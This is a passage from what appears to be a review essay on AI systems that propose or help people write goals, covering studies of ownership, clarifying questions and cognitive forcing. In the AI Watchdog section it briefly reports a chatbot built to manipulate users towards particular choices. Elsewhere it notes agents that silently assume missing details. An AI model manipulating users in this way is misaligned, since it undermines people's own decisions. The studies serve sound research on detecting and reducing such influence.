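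Two weeks later, 332 participants returned for a second survey. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken a concrete step towards at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of the AI group. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

The AI group's average sense of ownership was almost the same after two weeks (4.23), so there was no sign that people were coming to see the goals as their own. Unlike the people in the experiments with swapped photographs, these participants knew that they had not made the choice themselves.

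### How much ownership explains

Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the AI group's lower commitment was due to lower ownership. They multiplied how far AI authorship lowered ownership by how much commitment changed with each point of ownership among people in the same group.

AI authorship lowered ownership by about 2 points, and the published results imply that each point of ownership was associated with about 0.64 points of commitment. Lower ownership would therefore explain about 1.3 points, or roughly 85%, of the 1.5-point gap in commitment. SMART scores explained none of that gap. Ownership explained about 32% of the gap in what people did, though that estimate was very uncertain.

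These percentages do not prove that low ownership caused the loss, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals but not how much ownership people felt. They measured ownership two weeks before asking about action, which rules out acting on a goal as the source of the ownership. But a goal that suits someone badly could still lower both their ownership and their commitment.

The AI's goals may have been a poor fit. Participants rated how far each goal reflected what they truly wanted, and the AI's goals averaged 4.92 out of 7, compared with 6.30 for goals people wrote themselves. GPT-5.2 had only the reflection to work from, and the prompts for that reflection had avoided the subject of goals. Someone could write 100 words about a house move and never mention wanting to change jobs. A cleaner test would let everyone choose their own aims and then have the AI write the final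 wording for a random half of participants.

The loss was larger among people with low self-efficacy, meaning little confidence in their ability to succeed. The drop in commitment explained by reduced ownership was 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy, about 55% more than the 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above it. Drawing on earlier research, Chi and colleagues point out that people with low self-efficacy may be the most likely to ask an AI system for help. Their own experiment did not test this, because the researchers assigned the kind of goal each person received.

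That assignment also limits what the experiment shows about over-acceptance, because participants could not reject, edit or choose between the AI's goals. People who pick one of three suggestions might feel more ownership than people who have to copy out all three. Participants also reported their own actions. Someone with a loosely worded goal can count almost any effort as a step towards it, which may have favoured the group that wrote its own goals. It was also sensible to ignore any of the AI's goals that were unsuitable.

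### Examples and comments

The other two options leave the writing to the person. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of goal-setting help among 543 people in the UK. Each person set a goal that mattered to them, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and made an if-then plan, which names a situation and what the person will do when it arises.

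The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people type their own. The second led people through fixed steps with standard examples. The third replaced the standard examples with three tailored to the person's goal. The fourth used the fixed steps but checked each answer and asked about anything missing, with questions such as "When exactly do you want to achieve it?" It was instructed not to offer examples. The fifth combined all these features.

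| Help from the chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Fixed steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Fixed steps and tailored examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Fixed steps and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All of these | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Feedback on a person's own draft made goals more specific and plans better, but replacing standard examples with tailored ones improved neither. None of the more complex chatbots produced higher commitment than the simplest one, and people who used the full version of the chatbot had weaker intentions to act than people who had only read an explanation.

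The gain from feedback comes partly from how specificity was measured. Raters scored a goal's specificity by whether it had a time frame and a measurable outcome, and the feedback chatbot kept asking until people supplied both. The result shows that an AI system can get people to complete a checklist, which is useful if the checklist is right for the goal, but it does not show that people chose better goals.

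The result for examples is also narrow. People who followed the fixed steps without feedback saw either standard or tailored examples, so comparing them shows only that tailoring did not help. Adding tailored examples to the chatbot with fixed steps and feedback, which otherwise gave none, did not improve plans. It made goals slightly more specific, but the researchers advise treating that difference with caution. Participants had also already decided what to pursue. Examples might help more when someone has no goal in mind, but they might also do more to narrow the options that person considers.

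A lower intention to act may not be a bad result. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that spelling out a goal made people more aware of the effort involved. Someone who realizes that training for a marathon means running four times a week, and then loses interest, may have avoided a goal they would later have dropped. The chatbots may also have made people feel less in charge. The experiment ended once people had set their goals, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

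### A conversation compared with a questionnaire

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a later trial with a two-week follow-up. The trial randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month in one of three ways. One group typed in their goals without help. Another first answered written questions about their background, what energised them and their priorities. The third discussed similar topics with Leon, an AI career coach running on Claude Sonnet, for an average of 22 minutes.

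The researchers analysed data from the 323 people who completed both surveys and passed the attention checks. On a seven-point scale of progress, the AI group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the group without help 3.02. The AI group made modestly more progress than the group without help (d = 0.33), but its small lead over the questionnaire group could easily be due to chance (d = 0.08, p = 0.54).

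Two details make these comparisons less certain. The questionnaire group had to spend at least 20 minutes on the questions, and 53 people in it gave up during the first session. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look better than it was. In the group without help, 24 of the 105 people analysed had recorded no written goals. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from getting people to write something down.

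People who talked to Leon felt more accountable for their progress than people who filled in the questionnaire (d = 0.43), and those who felt more accountable reported more progress. The conversation did not make people's reasons for pursuing their goals more their own. Accountability can also be a drawback when a system suggests the goals, because someone who feels accountable for an unsuitable goal may work harder at it and take longer to give it up.

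The conversation also seems to have widened the range of goals. About 40% of the goals in the AI group were unrelated to work, compared with 13% in the group without help and 11% in the questionnaire group. The researchers had told Leon to help with careers but to follow people's own priorities if they differed. A model that asks about priorities before anyone proposes a goal may therefore narrow people's thinking less than one that starts by suggesting a goal.

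### The case for letting the AI choose

People are not especially good at choosing goals by themselves. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, note that a typical person has about 15 goals at a time and often lets urgent tasks crowd out important ones. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite research in which people who listed their objectives often left out some they later recognised as important. Molinaro and colleagues recommend that AI systems propose goals for people to shape and endorse.

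Goal-setting theory also gives only limited support to self-chosen goals. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* reports that early studies found people performed better with goals they had set themselves, but that Locke and Latham later concluded assigned goals work just as well if people hear the reason for them. Participants in the experiment by Chi and colleagues received finished goals, so a fairer trial of AI-written goals would include the reasoning behind each one. However, Locke and Latham were discussing goals such as those set by a supervisor, who may know better than the employee what the work requires. An AI system rarely knows better than the person what they want from their year.

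Software can have an advantage when a goal is a number and there is plenty of relevant data. In *Designing an AI Health Coach and Studying its Utility* (2019), experts rated exercise goals without knowing which ones an AI coach had selected. They judged the coach's goals safer, more attainable and more useful than plausible alternatives that another expert had picked, but also easier.

Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, gave 64 people either step targets that software adjusted to them or a fixed target of 10,000 steps a day. Over ten weeks, daily steps fell by 390 with adjusted targets and by 1,350 with the fixed target, according to the review *Mobile Apps for Weight Management*. The adjusted targets worked better than the fixed one, but neither group chose its own.

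A larger trial made that comparison, though without AI. Penn Medicine's *Choosing personal exercise goals then tackling them immediately is key* describes 500 patients with heart disease or a raised risk of it, who wore step trackers. Some chose their own step goals and others received a standard one, and some started on the full goal at once while others built up to it. Only the patients who chose their own goal and started at once clearly increased their activity, by about 1,384 steps a day more than patients without goals. The other groups with goals gained 500 to 600. Because trackers recorded the steps, this is stronger evidence about behaviour than people's own reports.

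Lieder and colleagues went furthest in trying to calculate which goal would benefit a person most. Users of their program named their most important life goal, which counted as 100%, and rated the value of their other goals against it. They also broke each goal into milestones and estimated the hours required. An algorithm turned these answers into points and recommended the goal whose next milestone earned the most points per hour.

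The researchers tested the program with 259 people. A third received the calculated recommendation, a third received a goal that the program picked at random from their own list, and a third named their most important goal for the week. People rated the calculated goals as less useful and less interesting than either the random goals or the ones people named themselves. Those given a calculated goal planned to spend a median of two hours on it in the next week, compared with eight hours for those who named their own.

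A simplified example shows what probably went wrong. Suppose finishing a thesis is worth 100 points and takes 1,000 hours, while tidying a desk is worth 2 points and takes one hour. The thesis earns 0.1 points per hour and the desk earns 2, so the program recommends tidying the desk. The thesis would need to be worth 2,000 points to match that rate, but the scale stopped at 100. Lieder and colleagues wanted the program to recommend important long-term goals, but it recommended quick ones.

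A better formula might fix this, and today's language models can ask about what a percentage leaves out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against AI-chosen goals in general, but better evidence that a calculation can look sensible to its designers and still favour the wrong goals. Users did not notice the problem either, since they were about as satisfied with the calculated recommendations as with the random ones.

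### Who writes the final words

These results may differ because of who wrote the final wording of the goal. Commitment fell sharply when GPT-5.2 wrote it. It changed little when people wrote their own goals and a chatbot only asked what was missing, and those goals became more specific. If this explanation is right, an AI system can ask many questions without much harm to people's sense of ownership, provided that they then write the goal themselves.

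This is an interpretation, because no experiment has compared all three options under the same conditions. The career trial fits it only loosely, because participants worked out their goals with Leon and were no less committed than the other groups, even though some of the wording may have been Leon's.

In the experiment by Lieder and colleagues, participants wrote every goal on their lists themselves but were less motivated when the program chose among them. The comparison was uneven because people in the third group rated the goal they had just called their most important. Still, the result suggests that choosing the goal matters as well as wording it. People may feel less ownership of a goal if the system chooses it and they rephrase it than if they choose it and the system helps with the phrasing.

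Some systems fall between these options. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that drafts long-term goals from screenshots of a person's computer use and asks the person to correct them. In one example, Tempo proposes "trying to relocate to a more affordable city", and the person changes it to "trying to build a stable home for a growing family". The edit changes the goal's purpose as well as its wording. In a week-long trial with 14 people, participants rated 80% of the system's goals as at least slightly accurate. The trial did not test whether participants acted on the goals. People who start from a draft may stay too close to it.

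Someone who writes a hasty goal may become attached to it, because people tend to value things more when they have put effort into making them, whatever the quality. This is a reason to have the AI comment on a person's draft.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on who will do the work and how much harm a wrong goal would do. If the software will do the work and a mistake would waste only a few minutes, the AI can write the goal. Ownership matters little when Poppins is about to generate feedback on a page, and writing all these goals by hand would take more time than it saved.

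If the person will have to act on the goal for days or longer, they should write it first, and the AI should then ask questions about it. If they cannot get started, the AI should first ask about their situation and then show a few examples of different kinds of goals, but the person should write the final version in their own words. People with little confidence may need more questions and examples, but they are also likely to lose the most commitment if the AI gives them a finished goal.

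Two common cases need input from both the person and the AI. For an agent's plan, the person can write the aim and the AI can write the steps. For a numerical target with safety limits, such as an exercise target after an illness, software can calculate a safe range and let the person choose a number within it.

Suppose Mary wants a goal for the coming month and tells an AI system that reviewers misunderstood her last two papers. If the AI writes the goal, it might propose, "By the 30th, I will revise the three least clear sections of my paper and have a colleague confirm that each is easy to follow." The goal is specific, measurable and plausible, so Mary accepts it. She may never ask whether her sentences or her argument confused the reviewers.

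If the AI offers examples, it might show her "Make the method section easier to follow", "Decide what the paper's main claim is" and "Ask two readers where they got lost". The second reminds her of a doubt she has had for weeks, and she writes, "Work out what I'm actually arguing." She chose and worded the goal herself, but she might not have thought of it if all three examples had been about clarity.

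If Mary writes first, she types "Fix the argument". The AI asks how she will know she has fixed it and when she wants to have it done. After some thought, she changes the goal to "By the 20th, explain the argument to my co-author in two minutes without notes." She wrote the new goal herself, but the AI's questions turned a vague intention into something she can try.

Those questions could also push her in the wrong direction. If the AI required a number, she might settle for a goal of cutting two pages, which is easy to measure but would leave the argument as it was. She should be able to skip any question and keep "Fix the argument" as her goal.

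## Asking people for their high-level goals

A system that infers people's objectives from their screens will miss a monthly goal that someone wrote in a paper notebook. To counter people's habit of accepting suggestions too readily, Lam and colleagues suggest asking them for their "macro-level goals" and using the answers to steer the objectives that the system infers. They give the idea half a sentence and did not test it.

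The attraction is that one carefully considered answer could improve many later suggestions. A careless answer could make just as many of them worse.

### Reordering Mary's objectives

Poppins gave "Enhance technical clarity" a slightly higher weight than "Strengthen evaluation presentation". Suppose Mary had already told it that she wanted this paper to "convince a sceptical reviewer". A model could score from 0 to 1 how well each objective fits that aim, and Poppins could multiply each weight by the score. The high-level goal and the fit scores here are invented:

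| Objective | Weight | Fit with the high-level goal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance technical clarity | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Strengthen evaluation presentation | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

The order reverses, and Poppins would start with the evaluation. This makes sense because a reviewer can understand every sentence and still doubt the results.

The formula is crude, however, because the two weights are so close that small differences in fit decide the order. If clarity has a fit of 0.5, the evaluation comes first whenever its fit exceeds 0.56. A language model might easily score the same objective 0.5 on one run and 0.6 on the next, so a designer should score each objective several times and show both objectives when their scores are close.

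Multiplying also buries necessary chores. If Mary has to fix her reference list before a deadline, that objective might have a weight of 10 but a fit of only 0.1. Its product would be 1, which puts it last. A gentler formula limits the influence of the high-level goal:

score = weight × (1 − *s* + *s* × fit)

Here *s* runs from 0, where the high-level goal has no effect, to 1, which gives the original formula. With *s* at 0.5, the evaluation scores 7.6, clarity 6.75 and the reference list 5.5. The evaluation still scores highest, but the reference list is no longer far below it. The evaluation scores higher than clarity once *s* exceeds about 0.27. No experiment shows what value *s* should have, so the designer has to choose one and see whether people prefer the results.

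Neither formula can add an objective that the system did not generate. If nothing but a new experiment would convince the reviewer, reordering the two candidates will not help. The high-level goal should therefore also go into the prompt that infers the objectives, so that it can affect which ones are generated.

Tempo, the system that infers long-term goals from screenshots, uses background information in this way. Sapkota and colleagues had people describe their lives before the week of observation, and Tempo used the descriptions at every stage of inference. Participants said 87% of the resulting goals reflected their priorities, compared with 73% when Tempo didn't have the descriptions. Their ratings of factual accuracy hardly differed. The descriptions helped Tempo identify what mattered to people, which screenshots show poorly.

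The descriptions also caused some confident mistakes. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer", and another thought Tempo had read too much into mundane actions because of the answers. The trial was too small to show how often such mistakes would happen.

### What to ask, and when

The simplest method is to ask an open question, such as "What do you most want this paper to achieve?" This suits people who already know what they want. Others may find it easier to judge examples or answer a series of questions.

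*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these methods in an early experiment with 388 people. In some groups, GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for the person to judge. Another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

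Asking people questions led to better predictions than having them write a paragraph in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although on the moral question the difference could be due to chance. People found answering questions about as demanding as writing a paragraph, or less so.

One problem with asking people to write a paragraph about their preferences is that they describe them inaccurately. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete case can also expose a gap between someone's stated goal and what they want. If Mary says she wants the paper to be clear, the system could ask whether she would be satisfied if reviewers found it easy to read but rejected it.

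The preferences in that experiment were narrow, and people could check them against examples within minutes. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to high-level goals by asking people what a social media feed was for. Each of their 400 participants described a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. An AI system then interviewed half of them, asking about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, the participant rated how much it mattered, from "mildly preferred" to "essential". The other half read instructions covering similar points and described their feed again.

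Everyone then compared the feeds from their first and second attempts. After an interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the old one and 23% had no preference. After written instructions, 33% preferred the new feed, 28% preferred the old one and 37% had no preference, which is no clear improvement. Many people who read the instructions barely changed what they had written. A text box with some advice above it is the simplest way to ask for a high-level goal, but this result suggests that the advice may add little.

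The interview had drawbacks. Some people found their new feeds repetitive. One person who wanted Star Wars posts got unrelated posts, probably because the extra requirements diluted the main request. People who were interviewed also rated posts from their original feed lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them more demanding. Participants judged the feeds in the same session, so they may have favoured the one they had worked harder on.

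The best time to ask is probably at the start of a project, before the system has suggested anything. Even then, a long interview can annoy someone who wants to begin. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three AI models. Some felt that a model instructed to explore their ideas first "wasted time". Of its users, 72% rated the experience 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the same model without that instruction and 84% for a model designed to explore ideas while writing. If the groups were equal in size, these gaps amount to one to three people, so the comments are more informative than the percentages.

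A very short prompt can make people think. In *Reflection on Purpose Changes Students' Academic Interests* (2024), students who reflected on their purpose before searching an online course catalogue wrote queries that were two to three words longer than other students' and more often gave reasons. The exercise did not make them more likely to return to the site.

These results support starting with one open question and adding others only if the answer is too general to guide a choice. If Mary answers "Get it accepted", the system could ask whether she would be more pleased by a reader who finds every sentence clear or by a reviewer who doubted the results and then came to believe them. She picks the reviewer and writes "convince a sceptical reviewer". She should also be able to answer "neither", because comparing two examples can narrow her thinking as much as a suggested goal can.

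Tempo's approach may work better for someone who can't name any goal, because none of its 12 opening questions asks for one. They cover the person's roles, routines, sources of stress, recent changes, and priorities in areas such as work, health and relationships.

### Storing the answer and using it

The system should store the goal in Mary's own words, with the date and the project it applies to. She should be able to see and edit it wherever she sees the objectives it affects. Once a person has edited a goal in Tempo, the program keeps the exact wording and blocks any later update that would rename, merge or delete it. Without such a rule, "convince a sceptical reviewer" could gradually turn into "improve the paper's persuasiveness and clarity" as the model rewrites its own notes.

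A stored goal can be sensitive. Sapkota and colleagues recommend protecting Tempo's record of a person's goals as carefully as a password, since it reveals motives as well as actions. *Dear Algo* (2026), a study of a system that remembers what people ask to see in their feeds, recommends that stored requests expire and that people be able to correct and delete them.

When the system uses Mary's high-level goal to suggest an objective, it should show the goal beside the suggestion, as in "Strengthen evaluation presentation, to convince a sceptical reviewer". Mary can then judge whether the objective would really serve that goal. The system could also suggest one objective inferred without the high-level goal, in case she is now working on something else.

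Some evidence suggests that a stated aim can still be useful after the person has given it. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) describes an assistant that asks what a person intends to do on their computer and alerts them when they drift from it. Over three weeks, people using it spent less time on unrelated activities than people whose software only reminded them of their intention or logged their activity. Each intention covered one session rather than a month, and the study measured whether people kept to their aim, not whether the aim was good.

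Stating aims also takes work. In *Bonsai* (2025), 15 Bluesky users spent several weeks using feeds they had described in plain language. Some enjoyed the process, while others struggled with the mental effort. Stating their aims also made them expect more of the results.

The evidence in *Dear Algo* comes from observing people who chose to make requests, and they may have differed from everyone else. *Dear Algo* proposes a better test, which would also suit the idea from Lam and colleagues. Everyone would state a high-level goal, but the system would use it for only a random half. If, a few days later, people in that half were more likely to still endorse the objectives they had accepted, the difference would be due to the system using their goals.

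The system should ask people about their goals again when something has changed. It should ask Mary about her goal for the paper when she submits it, when the reviews arrive, or when she keeps rejecting objectives that supposedly fit that goal. Sapkota and colleagues similarly suggest asking people to revisit old goals and alerting them when their behaviour no longer matches those goals.

### When to ask and when to assume

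Clarifying questions serve the same purpose on a smaller scale, by asking what a person wants from a single request. People often leave this out of the request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of three junior researchers who used an AI agent to search and summarise the literature. In 176 cases, a researcher later added information missing from the first query. The missing information included the scope of the question in 45% of cases, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

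Wen and colleagues then removed such details from standard test questions and gave the questions to three research agents. The agents answered the original questions less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not show a reader that an answer addressed the wrong question. The agents mostly filled the gaps with assumptions from their training, often even after detecting that something was missing.

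But a system that always asked would be tiresome. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) base the decision to ask on expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. Suppose Mary tells an agent to "improve this section", and the agent puts the chance that she means the prose at 70% and the argument at 30%. If an unwanted rewrite of the prose would waste 20 minutes, the expected regret of starting on the prose is 0.3 × 20, or 6 minutes, so a question that takes her 30 seconds is well worth asking. If she could undo the rewrite in one minute, the expected regret would be only 18 seconds, and the agent should go ahead and tell her what it assumed.

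This calculation gives a question's maximum value because it assumes the answer removes all doubt. If Mary doesn't know which she wants, her answer will tell the agent less, though the question may prompt her to decide.

People roughly follow this rule with each other. In the first of two experiments, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks are available. They were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when they couldn't guess and the list was long. When the list was short, they tended to recite all of it. A system with only two plausible readings of a request could likewise show a short sample of each instead of asking.

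In the second experiment, people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet or breaking down a door. The rating rose by about 20 points out of 100 when the instruction had two possible readings instead of one, but by only about 4 points when a mistake would be costly. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that people respond more to ambiguity than to the stakes. A system that copied them would ask too often about trivial matters.

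An agent also has to recognise when it is uncertain about a request. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means the person probably has an unstated preference about at least one open choice. The model must ask for clarification if its rating reaches a threshold that the designer sets.

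In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed important details from programming tasks and had one agent watch for missing information while another wrote the code. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together they solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. According to a summary on a programming blog, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%, and one that had the full instructions solved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered about 94% of the performance lost to the missing details.

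The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks, about three on each. On the tasks where they asked nothing, they did about as well as the agent that couldn't ask, so they had mostly skipped questions that weren't needed. With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the same setup asked more than three times as many questions and still solved 69.4% of the tasks. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, after it had committed to an approach, while the pair asked most of theirs early or midway.

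Later work is less favourable. *CONTRA* (2026) compared several methods on another set of programming tasks and found that the one from Edwards and Schuster often missed necessary questions, while a method that generates several programs and asks about their differences asked many unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* introduces a competing method, which scored best, but the comparison still shows that a model's ability to judge when to ask may not carry over from one set of tasks to another. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) points out that after deciding to ask, a model must also find a useful question, use the reply and know when to stop.

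All these programming tasks were made by removing details from a complete set of instructions, so the missing information existed. A person who is unsure what she wants has no complete instructions to draw on. The results are therefore a good guide to asking Mary which file she means, but a poorer guide to asking what her paper is for.

### When the high-level goal is the problem

A vague high-level goal doesn't change the order of the objectives. If Mary had written "write a good paper", both of her objectives might have a fit of 0.8. The products would be 7.2 for clarity and 6.4 for the evaluation, so clarity would still come first. A designer can test a new high-level goal on the person's last 20 or so sets of suggestions. If the goal never changes which objective comes first, the system should ask a more specific question.

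An outdated goal does more harm. Once a journal has accepted the paper, Mary no longer has a sceptical reviewer to convince, but the stored goal will still steer her towards her evaluation. The rule that stops a model from rewriting her words also keeps the goal in place after it no longer reflects what she wants. The system should therefore be able to ask Mary whether an old goal still applies, but only she should be able to change it.

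High-level goals can also conflict. Suppose Mary adds "submit by Friday", which has a fit score of 0.9 with clarity and 0.3 with reworking the evaluation, a larger job. Averaging the fit scores for her two high-level goals gives 0.7 for clarity and 0.6 for the evaluation, with products of 6.3 and 4.8. Clarity ranks first again, but the average doesn't show that her two aims favor different choices. She would learn more if asked which aim should guide today's work. Popowski and colleagues found priorities hard to capture even with importance ratings, because what matters most to someone often depends on the situation.

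The most serious failure occurs when the AI suggests the high-level goal too. People may invite this, since participants in the Tempo trial who rejected a goal often couldn't say what should replace it, and one wanted the program to "regenerate a couple options". Several accepted goals without checking the evidence because they found the goals flattering or reassuring. Sapkota and colleagues compare this to the Barnum effect, in which people believe a vague personality description is uniquely true of them. In the feed interviews, participants often repeated the AI's examples as their own preferences, sometimes copying and pasting them.

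Suppose Poppins proposed "become a clearer writer" as Mary's high-level goal, and she accepted it as quickly as she accepts everything else. Clarity might then have a fit of 1 and the evaluation 0.4, giving products of 9 and 3.2. Clarity's lead would grow from one point to almost six, and Poppins could present its original guess as following from Mary's own stated aim. Accepting a high-level goal too readily would affect every later suggestion, and the mistake would be harder to notice because the suggestions would all agree with each other.

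Asking people questions may be less risky than proposing answers. Li and colleagues found that people who had answered GPT-4's questions and people who had only written a paragraph judged the test cases similarly. But the study compared groups, so opposite shifts in individuals' judgments could have cancelled out. Li and colleagues also warned that such conversations might increase automation bias.

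A system can limit the damage by recording where each high-level goal came from. A goal Mary wrote unprompted could have its full influence on later suggestions. One she accepted from the AI could have a low value of *s* until she restates it in her own words some days later. If she can't think of a high-level goal, the system can leave the field empty and rank her objectives as before.

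## Having people enter goals by hand, first and at intervals

People who are shown suggested goals rarely write their own. Participants in the larger Poppins experiment did so in about 2% of cases. A designer can instead require manual goal entry, where people write the goal in their own words with no suggestions in view.

The system can ask for the person's goal every time before it suggests one. Or it can suggest goals as usual and pause now and then for the person to write one. Asking first keeps the suggestion from influencing the goal the person writes. With occasional pauses, the system still suggests most goals, so the pauses must mainly help by keeping people in the habit of thinking about what they want.

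### Answering before the AI does

Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes them think before they can accept an AI suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and short pauses can interrupt a doctor's snap diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

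For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note when the AI was unsure. Three other designs added forcing, meaning a step or a wait before the suggestion appeared. In one, people gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

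| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did no better than if they had picked from the list at random. People given forcing did better, but still much worse than people who had no AI.

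Forcing did not improve results across all the questions combined. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Because the AI was right on most questions, that small loss offset most of the gain on the questions it got wrong.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but both differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people tended to handle wrong suggestions best when using the ones they trusted and liked least.

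Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed such thinking more. Among the rest, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. So the evidence that forcing helps some people less comes from the harder part of the task.

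The group that gained more from forcing also liked it less. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other group's stayed at 3.93. A designer who relied on satisfaction scores might remove the forcing step for the people it helped most.

The three forcing designs produced similar results, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Fewer than 50 people on average used each design, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Writing goals first does leave a record that the designer can compare with the suggestion, and it avoids the loss of commitment that people showed when an AI wrote their goals.

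These benefits depend on the box starting empty. Grey example text, automatic completion or a panel of experts already chosen for "technical clarity" would reveal the system's guess to Mary before she typed anything. Once she has written "Fix the argument", the system can show its suggestion and let her keep either goal.

### Why forcing doesn't always work

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that monitors chatbot conversations and warns the user when the chatbot seems to be manipulating them. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards certain choices. People without the tool followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations.

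A plain warning at the moment of manipulation lowered that figure to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, it was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other two figures. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no clear effect, with or without forcing. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that typing made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that it helped.

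Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

One possible reason is that forcing only gives people a chance to use what they already know. The answer to the meal question was in the photograph, and people without AI found it about half the time. Nobody can tell from a case description whether a patient will become violent, and a person's first judgement may share the AI's bias. If this explains the failure, forcing should work better for goals people have already thought about than for goals they haven't settled. Mary has doubted her argument for weeks, so a blank box may remind her of that doubt, while someone without such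 a doubt may type the first thing that occurs to them.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder kind of forcing, in which people saw a suggested solution with only part of its explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in a second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, complete ones reduced it further. Making an answer easy to check worked best, as it did in the maze experiments, but this usually isn't possible with goals.

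Forcing may even make automation bias worse. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which it did, and links this effect to doctors tiring of alerts. A designer should therefore test manual entry on a random half of users before requiring it of everyone.

### Pausing the suggestions

To keep people from accepting inferred objectives too readily, Lam and colleagues suggest that a designer might "periodically pause the system for users to manually input objectives". They did not test the idea or say how often to pause.

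The proposal to have people enter goals by hand conflicts with the purpose of Lam and colleagues' system, Poppins. They designed it so that people would not have to start from scratch, because many find it hard to tell a language model what they want. One participant normally used language models only for tasks they could explain clearly. Pausing for people to enter goals by hand brings that difficulty back, especially for those whom the suggestions help most.

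The case for pausing depends on what happens over months of use. One participant felt "less proactive" with Poppins than with an ordinary chat program, although its detailed answers made them think more afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish a single act of overreliance from overdependence, in which someone repeatedly substitutes an AI system for their own judgement. They warn that people who do this may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves. If deciding what to work on is such a skill, occasional practice could preserve it even when every suggestion is good.

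### What a return to manual control did for monitoring

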